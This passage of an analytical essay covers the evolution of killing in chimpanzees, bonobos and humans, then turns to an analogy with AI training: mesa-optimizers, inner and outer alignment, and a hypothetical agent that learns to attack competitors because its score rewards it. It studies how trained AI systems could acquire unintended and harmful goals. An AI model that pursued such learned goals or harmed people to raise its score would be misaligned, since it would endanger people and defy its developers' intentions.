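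Wrangham uses the term "execution paradox" for the apparent contradiction that people became less aggressive by killing each other. His distinction between reactive and proactive aggression is meant to resolve it. The victims had often lost their tempers, while the executioners acted coldly and with a plan, so the killing selected for gentleness in everyday life without reducing the ability to kill. Wrangham acknowledges that this solution works only to the extent that the victims' offences were reactive. If groups also executed poisoners and schemers, they would have selected against some proactive aggression as well. A man who killed without the group's agreement risked being executed himself, so the executions would have favoured people who killed only when others approved.

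An execution looks like killing as a means, one of the three readings of "lethal drive". The men want to be free of a tyrant, and most would presumably be satisfied if he left for good. Killing him may be safer for them than a milder punishment, because he can't come back for revenge.

### Why chimpanzees didn't become gentler

Chimpanzees also kill males of their own community, and Boehm believed that they single out bullies. If so, the same process should have made chimpanzees gentler. In *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, Wrangham reviewed the 13 cases Boehm had collected of severe gang attacks on males within a community. Alpha males were among the attackers in six cases and were the victims in only three. Whoever led the attack was always the alpha afterwards, so the attacks rewarded domineering males.

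The attacks were also much less one-sided than raids on neighbours. More than half of these attacks involved five attackers or fewer, whereas nine of ten lethal attacks on males from other communities involved at least six. Attackers were hurt in three cases, and some victims had defenders. One attack continued on and off for more than two hours, whereas a typical raid lasts 10 to 20 minutes.

That long attack killed Pimu, the alpha male of a community at Mahale. Pimu was grooming with a rival, Primus, when he bit Primus on the hand for no obvious reason. Primus bit back, and they fought noisily while two other males tried to separate them. Nine minutes after the fight began, Primus had gone and Pimu was wounded. Four more males then arrived and immediately attacked Pimu, led by Alofu, who became the new alpha.

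Hunter-gatherers typically agree on the victim beforehand and choose someone to ambush him, often one of his relatives. Wrangham calls this targeted conspiratorial killing and says no other vertebrate is known to do it. Chimpanzees don't need to discuss a raid, because any outsider can be the target. To kill a member of their own group at little risk, they would have to agree on a victim and know who was on their side, which Wrangham thinks requires language.

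His evidence for this difference is thin. Nobody saw three of the 13 attacks, observers saw only five from the start, and they couldn't have seen a plan even if the chimpanzees had one. The attackers' poor performance is better evidence, because animals that could plan a killing would not usually let it become a two-hour fight in which they might be injured.

### The date and the weaknesses

Wrangham dates the change from signs of domestication in human skeletons, because no fossil can show that a death was an execution. The earliest known fossils of *Homo sapiens*, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 315,000 years old and have shorter faces, smaller teeth and weaker brow ridges than earlier humans. He concludes that strong selection against reactive aggression began shortly before 300,000 years ago.

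Genetic studies offer some support for human self-domestication. One theory traces the domestication syndrome to neural crest cells, which move through the embryo and help form the face and skin pigment. If fewer form, or they move more slowly, several traits of domesticated animals could appear together. Researchers have found that *Homo sapiens*, but not Neanderthals, has changes in genes that affect these cells. They estimate that selection on genes related to self-domestication took place 300,000 to 500,000 years ago. Like the fossils, these genes are evidence about temperament only if tameness and the physical traits go together.

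More direct evidence is inconclusive. About 5% of both Neanderthal and *Homo sapiens* skulls show injuries, but hunting accidents may have caused many of these injuries, and lighter skulls may break more easily.

Wrangham admits three problems with the execution hypothesis. Theorists have not worked out when subordinates gain by killing an alpha male, who might help them fight another group. Nobody knows how often people carried out executions in the Pleistocene. The hypothesis also has to explain why killing within the group had such different effects in chimpanzees and humans. The concept of targeted conspiratorial killing is meant to explain this difference.

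This last idea depends on when language became good enough for plotting. Weapons are a poor alternative explanation, since people had sophisticated spears by 400,000 years ago and there is no evidence of bows until 60,000 to 70,000 years ago. But Wrangham cannot explain why the ancestors of *Homo sapiens* would have developed better language than Neanderthals did. Some researchers think instead that people had to become tamer before complex language could evolve.

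In 2019 Wrangham compared nine explanations for the fall in reactive aggression or the rise in cooperation, including women's choice of gentler partners and competition between groups. He rejected most of them because they don't explain what stopped violent males from taking what they wanted. Among chimpanzees, for example, aggressive males can often force females to mate, so a female's preference for a gentler male may have little effect. Other researchers propose that groups drove bullies out without killing them. Wrangham replies that nobody has shown ostracism to be effective without the threat of execution. That is true, but nobody has shown that executions reduced reactive aggression either.

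He also uses the finding that societies that go to war more often tend to have more violence between individuals. This counts against the theory that groups won wars by becoming more peaceful internally. But it fits poorly with his own scheme, because it means that cultures with more of one type of aggression often have more of the other, even if selection could separate the two over a longer period.

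### Attacks that mix the two types

The psychologists Brad Bushman and Craig Anderson argued in 2001 that researchers should stop dividing aggression into two kinds, because real acts often combine features of both. A man whose brother has been murdered may be furious and still spend a month planning his revenge. The provocation and anger make the revenge reactive, while the planning makes it proactive. A robber who panics and shoots shifts from proactive to reactive aggression within seconds.

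*Maladaptive Aggression*, a review about children and adolescents, describes reactive and proactive aggression as distinct but partly overlapping, and reports the concern that a strict division could hold back treatment. *Neuropsychological assessment of aggressive offenders* notes that the same person can show both. *Cold-Blooded and on Purpose* accepts the overlap in behaviour but finds good evidence that the two types have related yet separate biological mechanisms. So researchers could score each attack or person on both types instead of choosing one.

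Pimu's death is hard to classify in this way. Wrangham counts most attacks within a community as reactive because they begin without a plan. But Pimu hadn't provoked Alofu, who apparently heard the fight, took advantage of a weakened rival and gained the top rank. Alofu's attack was proactive by the usual definition, but it was clearly improvised.

Mixed motives weaken Wrangham's contrast between reactive chimpanzees and proactive human executioners. His argument depends on a narrower difference, whether several individuals can agree in advance to kill a particular companion, and mixed motives don't affect that. But they make it hard to say that selection reduced one type of aggression and left the other alone, because many violent acts would count as both.

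### Bonobos in zoos and in the wild

Bonobos are the main evidence that self-domestication can happen in a wild ape. They have shorter faces, smaller teeth and smaller brains than chimpanzees, and Wrangham and others attribute these traits to selection against male aggression. On their account, females could band together against violent males and choose gentler mates, so the most aggressive males had fewer young.

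*Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (Bryon, Roth and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 groups of bonobos and nine of chimpanzees in European zoos. Observers recorded 3,243 aggressive acts among 189 animals aged seven or over, including charges and displays as well as blows and bites. The two species didn't differ clearly in their overall rate of aggression or their rate of attacks with physical contact. Bonobos made up two of the three most aggressive groups and two of the three least aggressive.

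The estimates are not very precise. Converted from the statistical model's logarithmic scale, the 95% interval for bonobos' overall rate of aggression runs from about half to 2.4 times the chimpanzees' rate. Male bonobos were an estimated half as aggressive as male chimpanzees, though the interval includes equal rates. Female bonobos were about 2.4 times as aggressive as female chimpanzees, which brought the overall averages close together. They also directed more aggression at males than female chimpanzees did, which fits the idea that females keep males in check.

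Studies of wild males disagree on whether bonobos or chimpanzees are aggressive more often. In *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees*, Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues (2024) followed 12 male bonobos at Kokolopori in the Democratic Republic of Congo and 14 male chimpanzees at Gombe. The bonobos were involved in aggressive acts 2.8 times as often as the chimpanzees, and in acts with physical contact 3.0 times as often. But another study, which Bryon and colleagues cite, found more physical aggression among chimpanzee males at Kalinzu in Uganda than among bonobo males at Wamba. Each study covered so few communities that differences between communities could easily look like differences between species.

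The Kokolopori results pose another problem for the bonobo self-domestication hypothesis. The two males with the highest rates of physical aggression fathered 80% of the offspring known to be sired by males in the study. If selection were still working against aggressive males there, we would expect them to father fewer offspring than other males.

Mouginot and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees fight less often than bonobos because their fights are more dangerous. Chimpanzee males had allies in 13.2% of their aggressive acts, compared with 1.0% for bonobos, so a chimpanzee who starts a fight may soon face several opponents. The Hawk–Dove game, a standard model of animal conflict, shows how this could work. Two animals compete for a prize worth V. Hawks fight for it, and the loser suffers an injury that sets it back by C, while Doves give way to Hawks. If C is greater than V, the share of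 Hawks settles at V/C, and a fight breaks out in (V/C)² of meetings. That is a quarter of meetings when C is twice V, and one in sixteen when C is four times V. A low rate of fighting can therefore reflect the danger of fights rather than a gentle nature.

These studies cast doubt on Wrangham's claims that selection tamed bonobos and that they have less reactive aggression than chimpanzees. They also weaken the case for using bonobos as a parallel for human evolution. They barely affect the large gap between apes and humans, since a threefold difference between two apes is small compared with a hundredfold difference from humans. Wrangham told Abraham that bonobos show hundreds of times as much reactive aggression as people do.

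None of the studies measured killing between groups, because zoo animals never meet a neighbouring community and the counts in the wild covered only aggression within communities. Bryon and colleagues also did not separate reactive from proactive aggression. The findings are therefore compatible with the older evidence that chimpanzees raid and kill their neighbours while bonobos rarely or never do. Infanticide seems absent in bonobos, although males do attack young animals, according to *Aggression by male bonobos against immature individuals* (2019).

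Mouginot and her colleagues note that dogs show less collective aggression between groups than wolves do, but not less of every kind of aggression within groups. Bonobos may have changed in a similar way. Wrangham describes almost the opposite pattern in humans, with calm inside the group and continued killing outside it, so neither dogs nor bonobos are a close precedent for the combination he wants to explain.

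## Evolutionary explanations of human homicide and war

Police and courts record who killed whom and often why, so researchers know far more about human killings than about chimpanzee ones. They still disagree about what evolution contributed. Among psychologists, Martin Daly and Margo Wilson treated most homicides as side effects of motives that evolved for other purposes, such as gaining status or keeping a mate, while David Buss and Joshua Duntley think selection favoured killing itself. A third possibility is that killers need only ordinary desires and the ability to plan.

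### Homicide as a side effect

Daly and Wilson (1988), in *Evolutionary Social Psychology and Family Homicide*, used homicide as an "assay" of conflict. Victims often don't report threats and beatings, but the police usually learn of deaths, so killings give a less biased sample of serious quarrels. This use of the data doesn't require that killing ever benefited anyone.

If evolved motives cause quarrels, the worst quarrels should occur where people's reproductive interests clash. A man can gain more than a woman from outdoing his rivals, because he can have children with several partners, and he has most to gain while he is young. According to Times Higher Education, Daly and Wilson therefore expected young men to kill more than older men in every culture and period, and most killings to be of men by men. The data largely fit these predictions. About 87% of killers are men. When Daly and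 Wilson compared Chicago with England and Wales, the homicide rate peaked among men in their twenties in both places, though it was many times higher in Chicago. Evolved motives might therefore explain why young men kill more than other people, but something else must explain most of the difference in rates between the two places.

Evolutionary theory predicts that people kill relatives less readily than non-relatives. Suppose a killer gains b extra offspring, after allowing for the risks, and the victim loses v. If the two share a fraction r of their genes through recent descent, selection favours the killing only if b > rv. For strangers r is close to 0, so almost any gain is enough, but a man who kills his brother (r = 1/2) must gain more than half of what the brother loses. Daly and Wilson found that only about 6% of homicide victims in Detroit in 1972 were blood relatives of their killers.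 Among people who lived with the killer, those not related by blood, mostly husbands and wives, were about 11 times as likely to be killed as blood relatives.

Daly and Wilson trace most killings of wives to men's wish to control women sexually. A husband who threatens his wife may stop her from leaving, but he loses her for good if he kills her. On their account, he has a conditional motive to control or punish her, and killing her goes beyond what selection favoured.

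### Stepchildren

Weekes-Shackelford and Shackelford (2004) report Daly and Wilson's finding that American children under two who lived with a stepparent were 100 times as likely to die by homicide as those living with both genetic parents. Daly and Perry (2022), in *Sexual Selection and the Treatment of Predecessors’ Progeny by Replacement Mates*, report that in Canada between 1974 and 1990, stepfathers beat preschool children to death at more than 120 times the rate of birth fathers. Even among stepfathers, the rate was less than one death a year per 3,000 children.

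These ratios depend heavily on how many small children live with stepfathers, which is hard to estimate because few do. One set of English cases involved 15 stepfathers and 14 presumed birth fathers. The stepfathers' rate is about 107 times as high as the birth fathers' if birth fathers outnumber stepfathers by 100 to 1 in homes with children of that age, but about 54 times as high if they outnumber them by 50 to 1.

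*Child Homicides by Stepparents* (2018) repeated Daly and Wilson's British analysis with newer homicide records and three population surveys. Young stepchildren faced about 16 times the risk that genetic children did. For live-in stepfathers, the ratio fell to about six after adjusting for the fathers' ages. Stepchildren over four were at no greater risk than genetic children. Daly has since defended the larger estimates. Even a sixfold difference is large, but men who move in with another man's baby may differ from other fathers in more than age.

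Male lions and langur monkeys also kill infants fathered by other males, and can benefit in the same way as male mice. Daly and Perry accept that this is an adaptation in those animals, but not in humans. Killing stepchildren is rare in every society, and there is no evidence that it ever raised the killers' fitness. The child's relatives might take revenge. The killers also act with what Daly and Perry call "spectacular inefficiency". Post-mortems often reveal weeks or months of earlier assaults, which would have left the mother with an injured child who needed more care. Daly and Perry think selection favoured caring more for one's own children, and that these killings are a rare and harmful extreme of the weaker attachment to stepchildren.

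The way the children die supports this. In Canada and Britain, over 80% of preschoolers killed by stepfathers died from beatings or other blunt force, compared with fewer than half of those killed by birth fathers. Among Canadian men who killed preschool children, 44% of birth fathers killed themselves at the scene, compared with 1.5% of stepfathers. Daly and Perry infer that stepfathers more often act out of rage and resentment, and birth fathers out of depression. Motives can be unclear even after a confession, though. A New Zealand man who fatally shook his partner's baby told police he had wanted to hurt the baby "until he wasn't there", but denied meaning to kill him.

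### Adaptations for killing

Buss and Duntley's homicide adaptation theory is based on the finality of death. A dead rival, unlike a beaten one, can't take revenge, compete for a mate or damage his killer's reputation. If killing was the best option in certain recurring situations, selection could have produced psychological mechanisms that detect those situations and make people more likely to kill. Buss and Duntley propose separate mechanisms for war, for killing infants, and for men and women who kill their partners. They also predict that people evolved defences against being murdered. They accept that killing usually did the killer more harm than good, and they don't think a killer must consciously intend the death.

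Their best-known evidence is a survey of murder fantasies. According to UT Austin News' *Human nature, mating motives may lead to murder, book theorizes* (2005), Buss surveyed 5,000 people and found that 91% of men and 84% of women had imagined committing a murder at least once, often in detail. Among men who had imagined killing their partners, 54% had done so because she ended the relationship, while women's fantasies most often followed repeated abuse. Real killings tend to have the same triggers. Buss and Duntley argue that a theory of killing as a side effect can't explain why people spend so much time planning murders in their heads.

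However, the fantasies are far more common than the killings. At the American homicide rate for 2006, about one person in 225 would die by homicide over a 78-year lifetime. If each victim had a different killer and 87% of the killers were men, about one man in 130 would kill someone. So even if all these killers had fantasised first, fewer than 1% of the men with fantasies would ever kill. Buss found that 72% of murderers reported having fantasies before the crime, but most people who never kill have them too, so this can't show that fantasies lead to murder.

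Buss reports that men rated themselves four times as likely to act on their homicidal fantasies if nobody would find out. But fear of punishment would restrain people whether or not they had a special mechanism for killing. The fantasies don't require such a mechanism either, since people imagine many ways to deal with someone they hate, and killing that person is an obvious one.

*Conceptual Issues with Evolutionary Psychology*, a post on the blog Traditions of Conflict, also objects that Buss and Duntley rely on plausibility where they need evidence that such killings increased men's reproductive success. Some societies teach men that honour requires them to kill, which could explain these killings without a "mate-killing module". Windzio and Baier (2023), in *Honor in the Wild*, describe codes of honour as a way to deter attacks where no state will punish them. They surveyed more than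 25,000 pupils aged 15 and found that a pupil's commitment to retaliation had less effect on violence in classes where many others shared it. Pupils may hold back when their targets are likely to retaliate. But evolved mechanisms could also respond to local risks, as Buss and Duntley expect, so cultural variation doesn't refute their theory.

In reply to Daly and Wilson, Buss and Duntley ask why selection didn't eliminate killing if it was always a mistake that reduced the killer's fitness. Selection could still have favored the motive behind killing if its benefits outweighed the losses from these mistakes. Suppose that readiness to fight for status raises a man's fitness by an average of g per quarrel, and that a fraction e of his quarrels end in a killing that lowers his fitness by K. The readiness spreads if g > eK. If one quarrel in 1,000 ends in a killing and K is 100 times as large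 as g, the killings cancel only a tenth of what he gains by fighting.

Selection would still favour a safeguard against lethal overreactions if it had few drawbacks. Buss and Duntley point out that if the safeguard blocked killing only when killing would harm the killer's fitness, the result would look much like an adaptation for killing. They also fairly note that murders people plan for months are hard to explain as overreactions, though general intelligence could account for them.

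### A prediction from other mammals

Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016), in *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, tried to estimate how much lethal violence humans inherited. They collected records of more than four million deaths in 1,024 mammal species and calculated the percentage caused by members of the same species. Such deaths occurred in almost 40% of the species, but the average across all species was only 0.3%. Closely related species tended to have similar percentages, and the percentages were high in primates and in species that were both social and territorial.

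Because relatives resemble each other, the team could predict the human percentage from our place in the family tree. The idea is easiest to see with a single relative. Let x be the relative's percentage, μ the average for mammals, and ρ the correlation we would expect from shared ancestry. The prediction for humans is

μ + ρ(x − μ)

With μ at 0.3% and invented values of 4% for x and 0.5 for ρ, the prediction is 2.15%. The actual analysis used the whole family tree, including Neanderthals, and predicted 2.0%, or one death in fifty. The same method gave 2.3% around the origin of primates and 1.8% for the ancestor of the apes.

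Gómez and colleagues then compared the prediction with data from about 600 human populations. The share of deaths caused by other people was close to the predicted 2% in prehistoric bands and tribes, well above it in many later societies, and below it in modern states. They concluded that humans inherited a propensity for violence, which culture can raise or lower.

The 2% figure covers very different kinds of death. For animals, the team combined infanticide, cannibalism and fights between groups with maternal abandonment and accidental injuries. For humans, they combined war, murder, execution and infanticide. A relative whose males often kill infants could therefore raise the prediction for humans even if its adults never raid their neighbours. The data on prehistoric people are also uneven, because many fatal wounds leave no mark on bone. The prediction's margin of only ±0.02 percentage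 points comes from averaging across models and doesn't reflect these problems.

In *Origins of violence*, Majolo, Wakes and Ruta (2026) criticise this pooling and separate five types of aggression in 100 kinds of primates, including humans. Infanticide occurred in 65% of them, killing of adults from other groups in 22%, and killing of adults within the group in 19%. Primates that showed one type of killing tended to show the others, with estimated correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5. But killing was not clearly linked to milder aggression. For example, the correlation between mild fights with other groups and killing their adults was −0.01 (95% interval −0.59 to 0.55).

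This is some evidence against the idea that killing is merely a by-product of a generally fierce temperament. But the interval is too wide to rule out a moderate link. The data also record only whether anyone had ever seen or reliably inferred a killing, so well-studied species are more likely to be classified as killers. Daly and Wilson's account is harder to test this way because it concerns specific motives such as jealousy, which counts of chases and bites don't measure.

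### The case that raiding is ancient

In their 2012 paper, Wrangham and Glowacki applied the imbalance-of-power hypothesis to human raiding as well. They looked at nomadic hunter-gatherers who lived beside other nomadic hunter-gatherers, since foragers who live beside more powerful farmers may have learned not to fight them. In these societies, men preferred ambushes and surprise raids to open battles. Wrangham and Glowacki attributed self-sacrifice in war to cultural rewards, punishment and coercion. They thought it was unknown whether humans have psychological adaptations specifically for war.

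The economist Samuel Bowles thinks that war could have favoured self-sacrifice genetically. In 2009 he asked whether wars between ancestral groups were deadly enough for altruism to spread. An altruist, in this sense, helps his group at a cost to his own reproduction. He does worse than companions who stay safe, but groups with many altruists may win more wars. A simplified condition for altruism to spread is

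B/c > (1 − F)/F

Here c is how much altruism lowers each altruist's reproductive success, B is how much a group's average reproductive success would rise if its members went from no altruists to all altruists, and F is the share of genetic variation that lies between groups. If F is 0.08, B must be at least 11.5 times c. So if altruism reduces a man's expected offspring by 3%, going from no altruists to all altruists must raise his group's average success by about 35%. Only a large and frequent advantage, such as winning wars that destroy the losers, is likely to be enough.

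Bowles estimated how deadly these wars were from 15 archaeological sites and eight more recent hunter-gatherer populations. In both sets, war caused an average of about 14% of adult deaths, enough in his model for altruism to evolve even if it considerably reduced the altruist's own reproductive success. The anthropologist Douglas Fry objected that many of the deaths among the Aché of Paraguay and the Hiwi of Venezuela, two of the eight populations, were killings by settlers or ranchers. Excluding both lowers the average for the recent populations to about 11%, so this objection alone doesn't overturn the result.

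Bowles's model explains why men might risk their lives for their group. It doesn't require them to want anyone dead. A man could fight bravely because he loves his companions, and kill only to protect them.

### The case that war is recent

In 2013, Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined 148 lethal events in 21 nomadic forager societies. Lone attackers caused more than half. Almost two-thirds resulted from accidents, disputes between families, executions within the group or personal motives such as rivalry over a woman. Fry and Söderberg classed most of the events as homicides, some as feuds and only a minority as war.

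Nearly half of the events came from one society, the Tiwi of northern Australia, which Fry and Söderberg regarded as exceptional. But the Tiwi had no farming neighbours, so by Wrangham and Glowacki's standard they are a better guide to the distant past than foragers surrounded by farmers or controlled by a colonial state. The answer therefore depends partly on which societies are counted as typical.

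| Data | What they measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bowles's archaeological sites and hunter-gatherers | Share of adult deaths caused by war | About 14% |
| Fry and Söderberg's lethal events | Who killed whom, and why | Mostly homicides, with a minority classed as war |
| Gómez and colleagues' prehistoric bands and tribes | Share of all deaths caused by any kind of killing | About 2% |

The first two results are compatible. If 30% of adults died violently and a third of those deaths happened in war, most killings would be homicides, yet war would still cause 10% of adult deaths. The !Kung of southern Africa, known for being peaceful, had 22 homicides over about 50 years in a population of roughly 1,500. Their annual homicide rate was therefore about 29 per 100,000 people, five times the American rate in 2006.

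The first and third results do conflict. Gómez and colleagues suggest that their figure is lower because they included more populations and gave larger samples more weight. If six of 20 skeletons at one site show fatal wounds, and eight of 400 at another, the two sites' rates average 16%, but only 3.3% of all the skeletons have such wounds. Weighting by size makes small massacre sites count for less, although a few huge cemeteries can then dominate the result.

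The even higher figures in popular accounts come from peoples who grow crops, such as the Yanomamö of the Amazon and the Dani and Mae Enga of New Guinea, so they are poor evidence about people who lived before farming. One such figure is the claim that one in three Yanomamö men died by violence.

Ferguson, who blames human disturbance for much chimpanzee killing, argues that war usually began after people settled down, stored food and developed social ranks. He reviewed 21 prehistoric cases that the psychologist Steven Pinker had used as evidence of ancient war, and found that some were duplicates and some sites had only one violent death. He also points out that several hundred skeletons of Natufians, who lived in the Near East shortly before farming began, show hardly any signs of violence.

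A lack of wounds is stronger evidence against war when the sample of skeletons is larger. If 1% of people died with wounds that show on bone, the chance of finding no such wounds would be 37% in a sample of 100 skeletons but less than 2% in a sample of 400. The Natufian evidence is therefore quite good for one region. Remains from much earlier periods are too scarce to show that war was absent.

Some foragers attacked each other before farming reached them. At Jebel Sahaba in Sudan, 41 of 61 people in a cemetery at least 13,400 years old had injuries, and some of the injuries had healed, which suggests repeated attacks. *A massacre of early Neolithic farmers in the high Pyrenees* states that the idea of a non-violent past has been disproved but that the extent of violence among hunter-gatherers is still debated. Jebel Sahaba rules out the view that war requires farming, but it is compatible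 with Ferguson's view that most earlier people lived without war.

### Whether warriors had more children

Even if war is ancient, selection favours a motive to kill only if killers leave more descendants. The anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon reported in 1988 that Yanomamö men who had taken part in a killing had about three times as many children as those who hadn't. Ferguson replied that the killers were older on average and more often headmen, and that Chagnon's comparison left out men who had died in revenge attacks.

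Later studies differ on whether warriors have more wives and children. Among the Waorani of Ecuador, Stephen Beckerman and colleagues found in 2009 that the more aggressive warriors had no more wives than other men and fewer children who survived to adulthood. But among the Nyangatom, herders in East Africa, Glowacki and Wrangham found in 2015 that older men who had joined many stealth raids had more wives and children than other older men. Nyangatom raiders take livestock, which men need to pay for a marriage, so raiding helps them have children partly because of a local custom. Among people with no herds, raiding might bring only a risk of revenge.

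### Peace between groups

Humans, unlike chimpanzees, can form lasting friendly relationships between groups. Glowacki examined how this became possible in *The evolution of peace* (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, 2024). Two groups may both gain more from trade than from fighting, but a few young men can still start a war by stealing cattle or avenging an insult. To keep the peace, each group has to restrain its own members, for instance through leaders who punish unauthorised raids.

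Glowacki argues that cooperation between groups has been important for at least 300,000 years, but that the conditions for lasting peace appeared only in the past 100,000 years and coexisted with occasional violence. He adds that the institutions that allow peace also allow larger wars, because leaders who can stop a raid can also organise an army.

On this account, people in a peaceful society may have the same motives as people in a warlike one but better ways of controlling them. That is plausible, but it makes the claim that raiding has evolved roots harder to test, since neither a warlike nor a peaceful society would be evidence against it.

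### Why the same killings fit different explanations

Suppose a man ambushes a rival who has been courting his wife. Buss and Duntley would say that the rivalry activated a mechanism that evolved because such killings once paid. But he might just want to keep his wife and have decided that this was the surest way. Selection would tie a killing mechanism to situations where killing tends to pay, and a good planner would kill in many of the same situations. Let S stand for a specialised motive to kill, G for a general planner with ordinary motives, and E for the evidence. Bayes' rule gives

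P(S|E) / P(G|E) = P(S) / P(G) × P(E|S) / P(E|G)

If both explanations make the evidence equally likely, the evidence shouldn't change anyone's mind about which is right, and more data of the same kind won't help. Buss examined 429,729 homicide files from the FBI. We can learn a great deal from such files about who kills whom, but not whether the killers had a specialised motive.

In Chicago, half of the wives killed by their husbands after a separation died within two months of it. Buss thinks the danger is greatest when the husband realises his wife won't come back. But excessive jealousy could produce the same timing, as could a vindictive man calmly planning the murder. The evidence from war is similarly ambiguous. A preference for surprise attacks on outnumbered victims fits the imbalance-of-power hypothesis, but any competent planner who wanted to survive would also choose such attacks.

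If humans evolved a specialised motive to kill, they would give the argument from evolution a second example, besides chimpanzees, of selection producing such a motive. If people are instead general planners, human murder is better evidence that intelligent agents may kill as a means to ordinary goals.

### Tests that could separate them

Researchers could look for cases where the evolutionary benefit of killing differs from the present benefit. A general planner should be as willing to kill for life insurance as for an equally valuable prize that existed in the ancestral past, if the risks are the same. A specialised mechanism should respond more strongly to the ancestral prize, and should sometimes respond to ancestral cues even when there is nothing to gain. Ordinary jealousy also responds to such cues, so the test would have to show a specific inclination to kill, beyond a stronger wish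 to punish or frighten a rival.

Researchers could extend Buss's surveys by asking people who imagine killing a rival whether they would be equally satisfied if he moved abroad and never came back. Those who only wanted him out of the way should say yes. Those who still wanted him dead might have his death as a terminal goal, though they might also want revenge or doubt that he would stay away.

Brain evidence might be more decisive. If an injury or drug changed people's willingness to kill but left their anger, fear and planning intact, that would suggest a separate mechanism for killing, like the mouse brain cells that affect attacks on pups but not fights between adults. Nobody has found such a mechanism in humans, and ethical limits make the search hard.

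To test whether war is ancient, archaeologists would need a large sample of skeletons from before farming, chosen without regard to their wounds. Ancient DNA could help show whether victims and survivors came from different communities. If wounds were common, selection would have had more opportunity to shape motives for raiding, but the bones couldn't show whether it did.

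## How natural selection and gradient training resemble each other

Premise 3 of the argument from evolution is that AI training resembles natural selection in the respects that gave some animals motives to kill. Much of the discussion goes back to a paper by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* uses evolution to illustrate how a trained system could acquire a goal that nobody chose for it.

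Hubinger and his co-authors point out that a search can produce something that doesn't itself search. People came up with the bottle cap by looking for a good way to keep water in a bottle, but the cap doesn't look for anything. A chess program does search, because it compares possible moves and picks the one that scores best. Training might produce a neural network that works like the chess program, even if its developers didn't plan for this. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below", and calls the training process above it the base optimizer. Training selects networks by the base objective, which the developers write. The network selects its actions by the mesa-objective, which it has only because acting on it scored well in training.

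The two objectives can favor the same behavior throughout training and different behavior later. Suppose an agent earns a point for reaching a door, in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things will score equally well. In a maze with blue doors and a red chair, the second agent will go to the chair. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar case that happened in practice. An agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin.

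In the comparison with evolution, natural selection is the base optimizer and fitness is the base objective. Plants only follow rules that selection built into them, whereas humans make plans, though seldom to spread their genes. Hubinger and his co-authors say in a footnote that this is only an "evocative analogy" and to some extent an existence proof, and that they don't expect it to survive close scrutiny. Even so, the analogy is enough for the weak conclusion, which is only about what is possible. Their terms also fit the chimpanzees imperfectly, because a male who attacks whenever he has allies and sees a lone stranger could be following a built-in rule, as plants do, without weighing alternatives.

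Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on evolution much more heavily in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* presents the argument of their fourth chapter as a reply to the natural hope that developers will end up with friendly AI systems if they keep selecting ones that respond in a friendly way. Soares gave a short version of the reply on the podcast Clearer Thinking, also using the human taste for rich food. He argued that a small difference between what people pursued and what had helped them grew large once they could make Oreos and Doritos, and he expects the helpfulness of today's AI systems to break down in a similar way. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* retells the book's example of sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy, though the reviewer is unsure how literally to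 take the comparison.

### Contraception and killing as precedents

Contraception is the usual example of an evolved motive that no longer reliably produces the result it was selected for. Selection favoured sexual desire because it led our ancestors to have children, and they didn't also need to want as many descendants as possible. Couples who use contraceptives can satisfy that desire without having children. The corresponding worry about AI is that a system will learn to pursue something that accompanied a high score in training, and will keep pursuing it in situations where the two no longer occur together.

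If the imbalance-of-power hypothesis is right, male chimpanzees who joined attacks on outnumbered neighbours tended to leave more descendants. On this account, the urge to attack spread because it served fitness, in part by weakening the neighbours. The precedent is therefore a warning about what an objective rewards, as well as about how a learned motive might depart from that objective.

Hubinger and his co-authors distinguish two alignment problems. Inner alignment means making the learned objective match the base objective, and outer alignment means making the base objective match what the developers intend. Contraception is roughly a failure of inner alignment. Killing is closer to a failure of outer alignment, although the match is loose because natural selection has no intentions.

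In the simulated forest, disabling a lone competitor brings an agent more fruit, which raises the score the developer defined. An agent that wanted exactly what the score measured would still attack, so making its goal match the score more closely would not prevent attacks. The developer would have to change the score or the forest, for example by deducting points for injuries or by scoring every agent on the total fruit the group gathers.

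*The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, mentions that selecting the hens that lay the most eggs in a coop produces aggressive hens that make their neighbours less productive. Suppose four hens lay ten eggs each until one starts bullying the others, after which she lays 11 and they lay eight each. A breeder who picks the best layer will pick the bully, although the total has fallen from 40 eggs to 35. The geneticist William Muir reported in 1996 that he had selected whole cages of hens instead of individuals. Annual mortality fell from 68% to under 9% within a few generations.

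The optimist in the dialogue concludes that such results surprise only breeders who haven't thought carefully about what they are selecting for. This argument is more convincing for hens than for large AI systems, whose developers may train them on thousands of tasks without knowing every way to score well on each. But if training rewards an attack, the attack happens during training, where a developer has a chance to see it. Behavior that departs from what training rewarded, as contraception departs from what natural selection favored, may not appear until the system meets conditions that training never included.

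A motive can persist after the advantage that produced it is gone. A castrated male at Gombe kept joining patrols, though this could no longer help him have offspring. Likewise, an agent that learned to attack because attacks brought it fruit might continue after its developer had removed that advantage. In that case, correcting the score late in training might not remove the motive.

### The Price equation

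The Price equation, named after the population geneticist George Price, describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is an individual's value for the trait, z̄ is the population average, and Δz̄ is the change in that average. An individual's relative fitness w is its number of offspring divided by the average number, so w averages 1. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. In the last term, Δz is the difference in the trait between an individual's offspring and the individual, and E is the average over the population. The first term measures the effect of selection, and the second measures the effect of anything that changes the trait between parent and offspring, such as mutation.

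To apply the equation to killing, let z be 1 for animals that readily attack lone strangers and 0 for the others. The average z̄ is then simply the share of ready attackers, p. Suppose that a ready attacker leaves 1 + s offspring for every one that another animal leaves, and that offspring always resemble their parents. The second term is zero, and the first gives

Δp = p(1−p)s / (1 + ps) ≈ p(1−p)s

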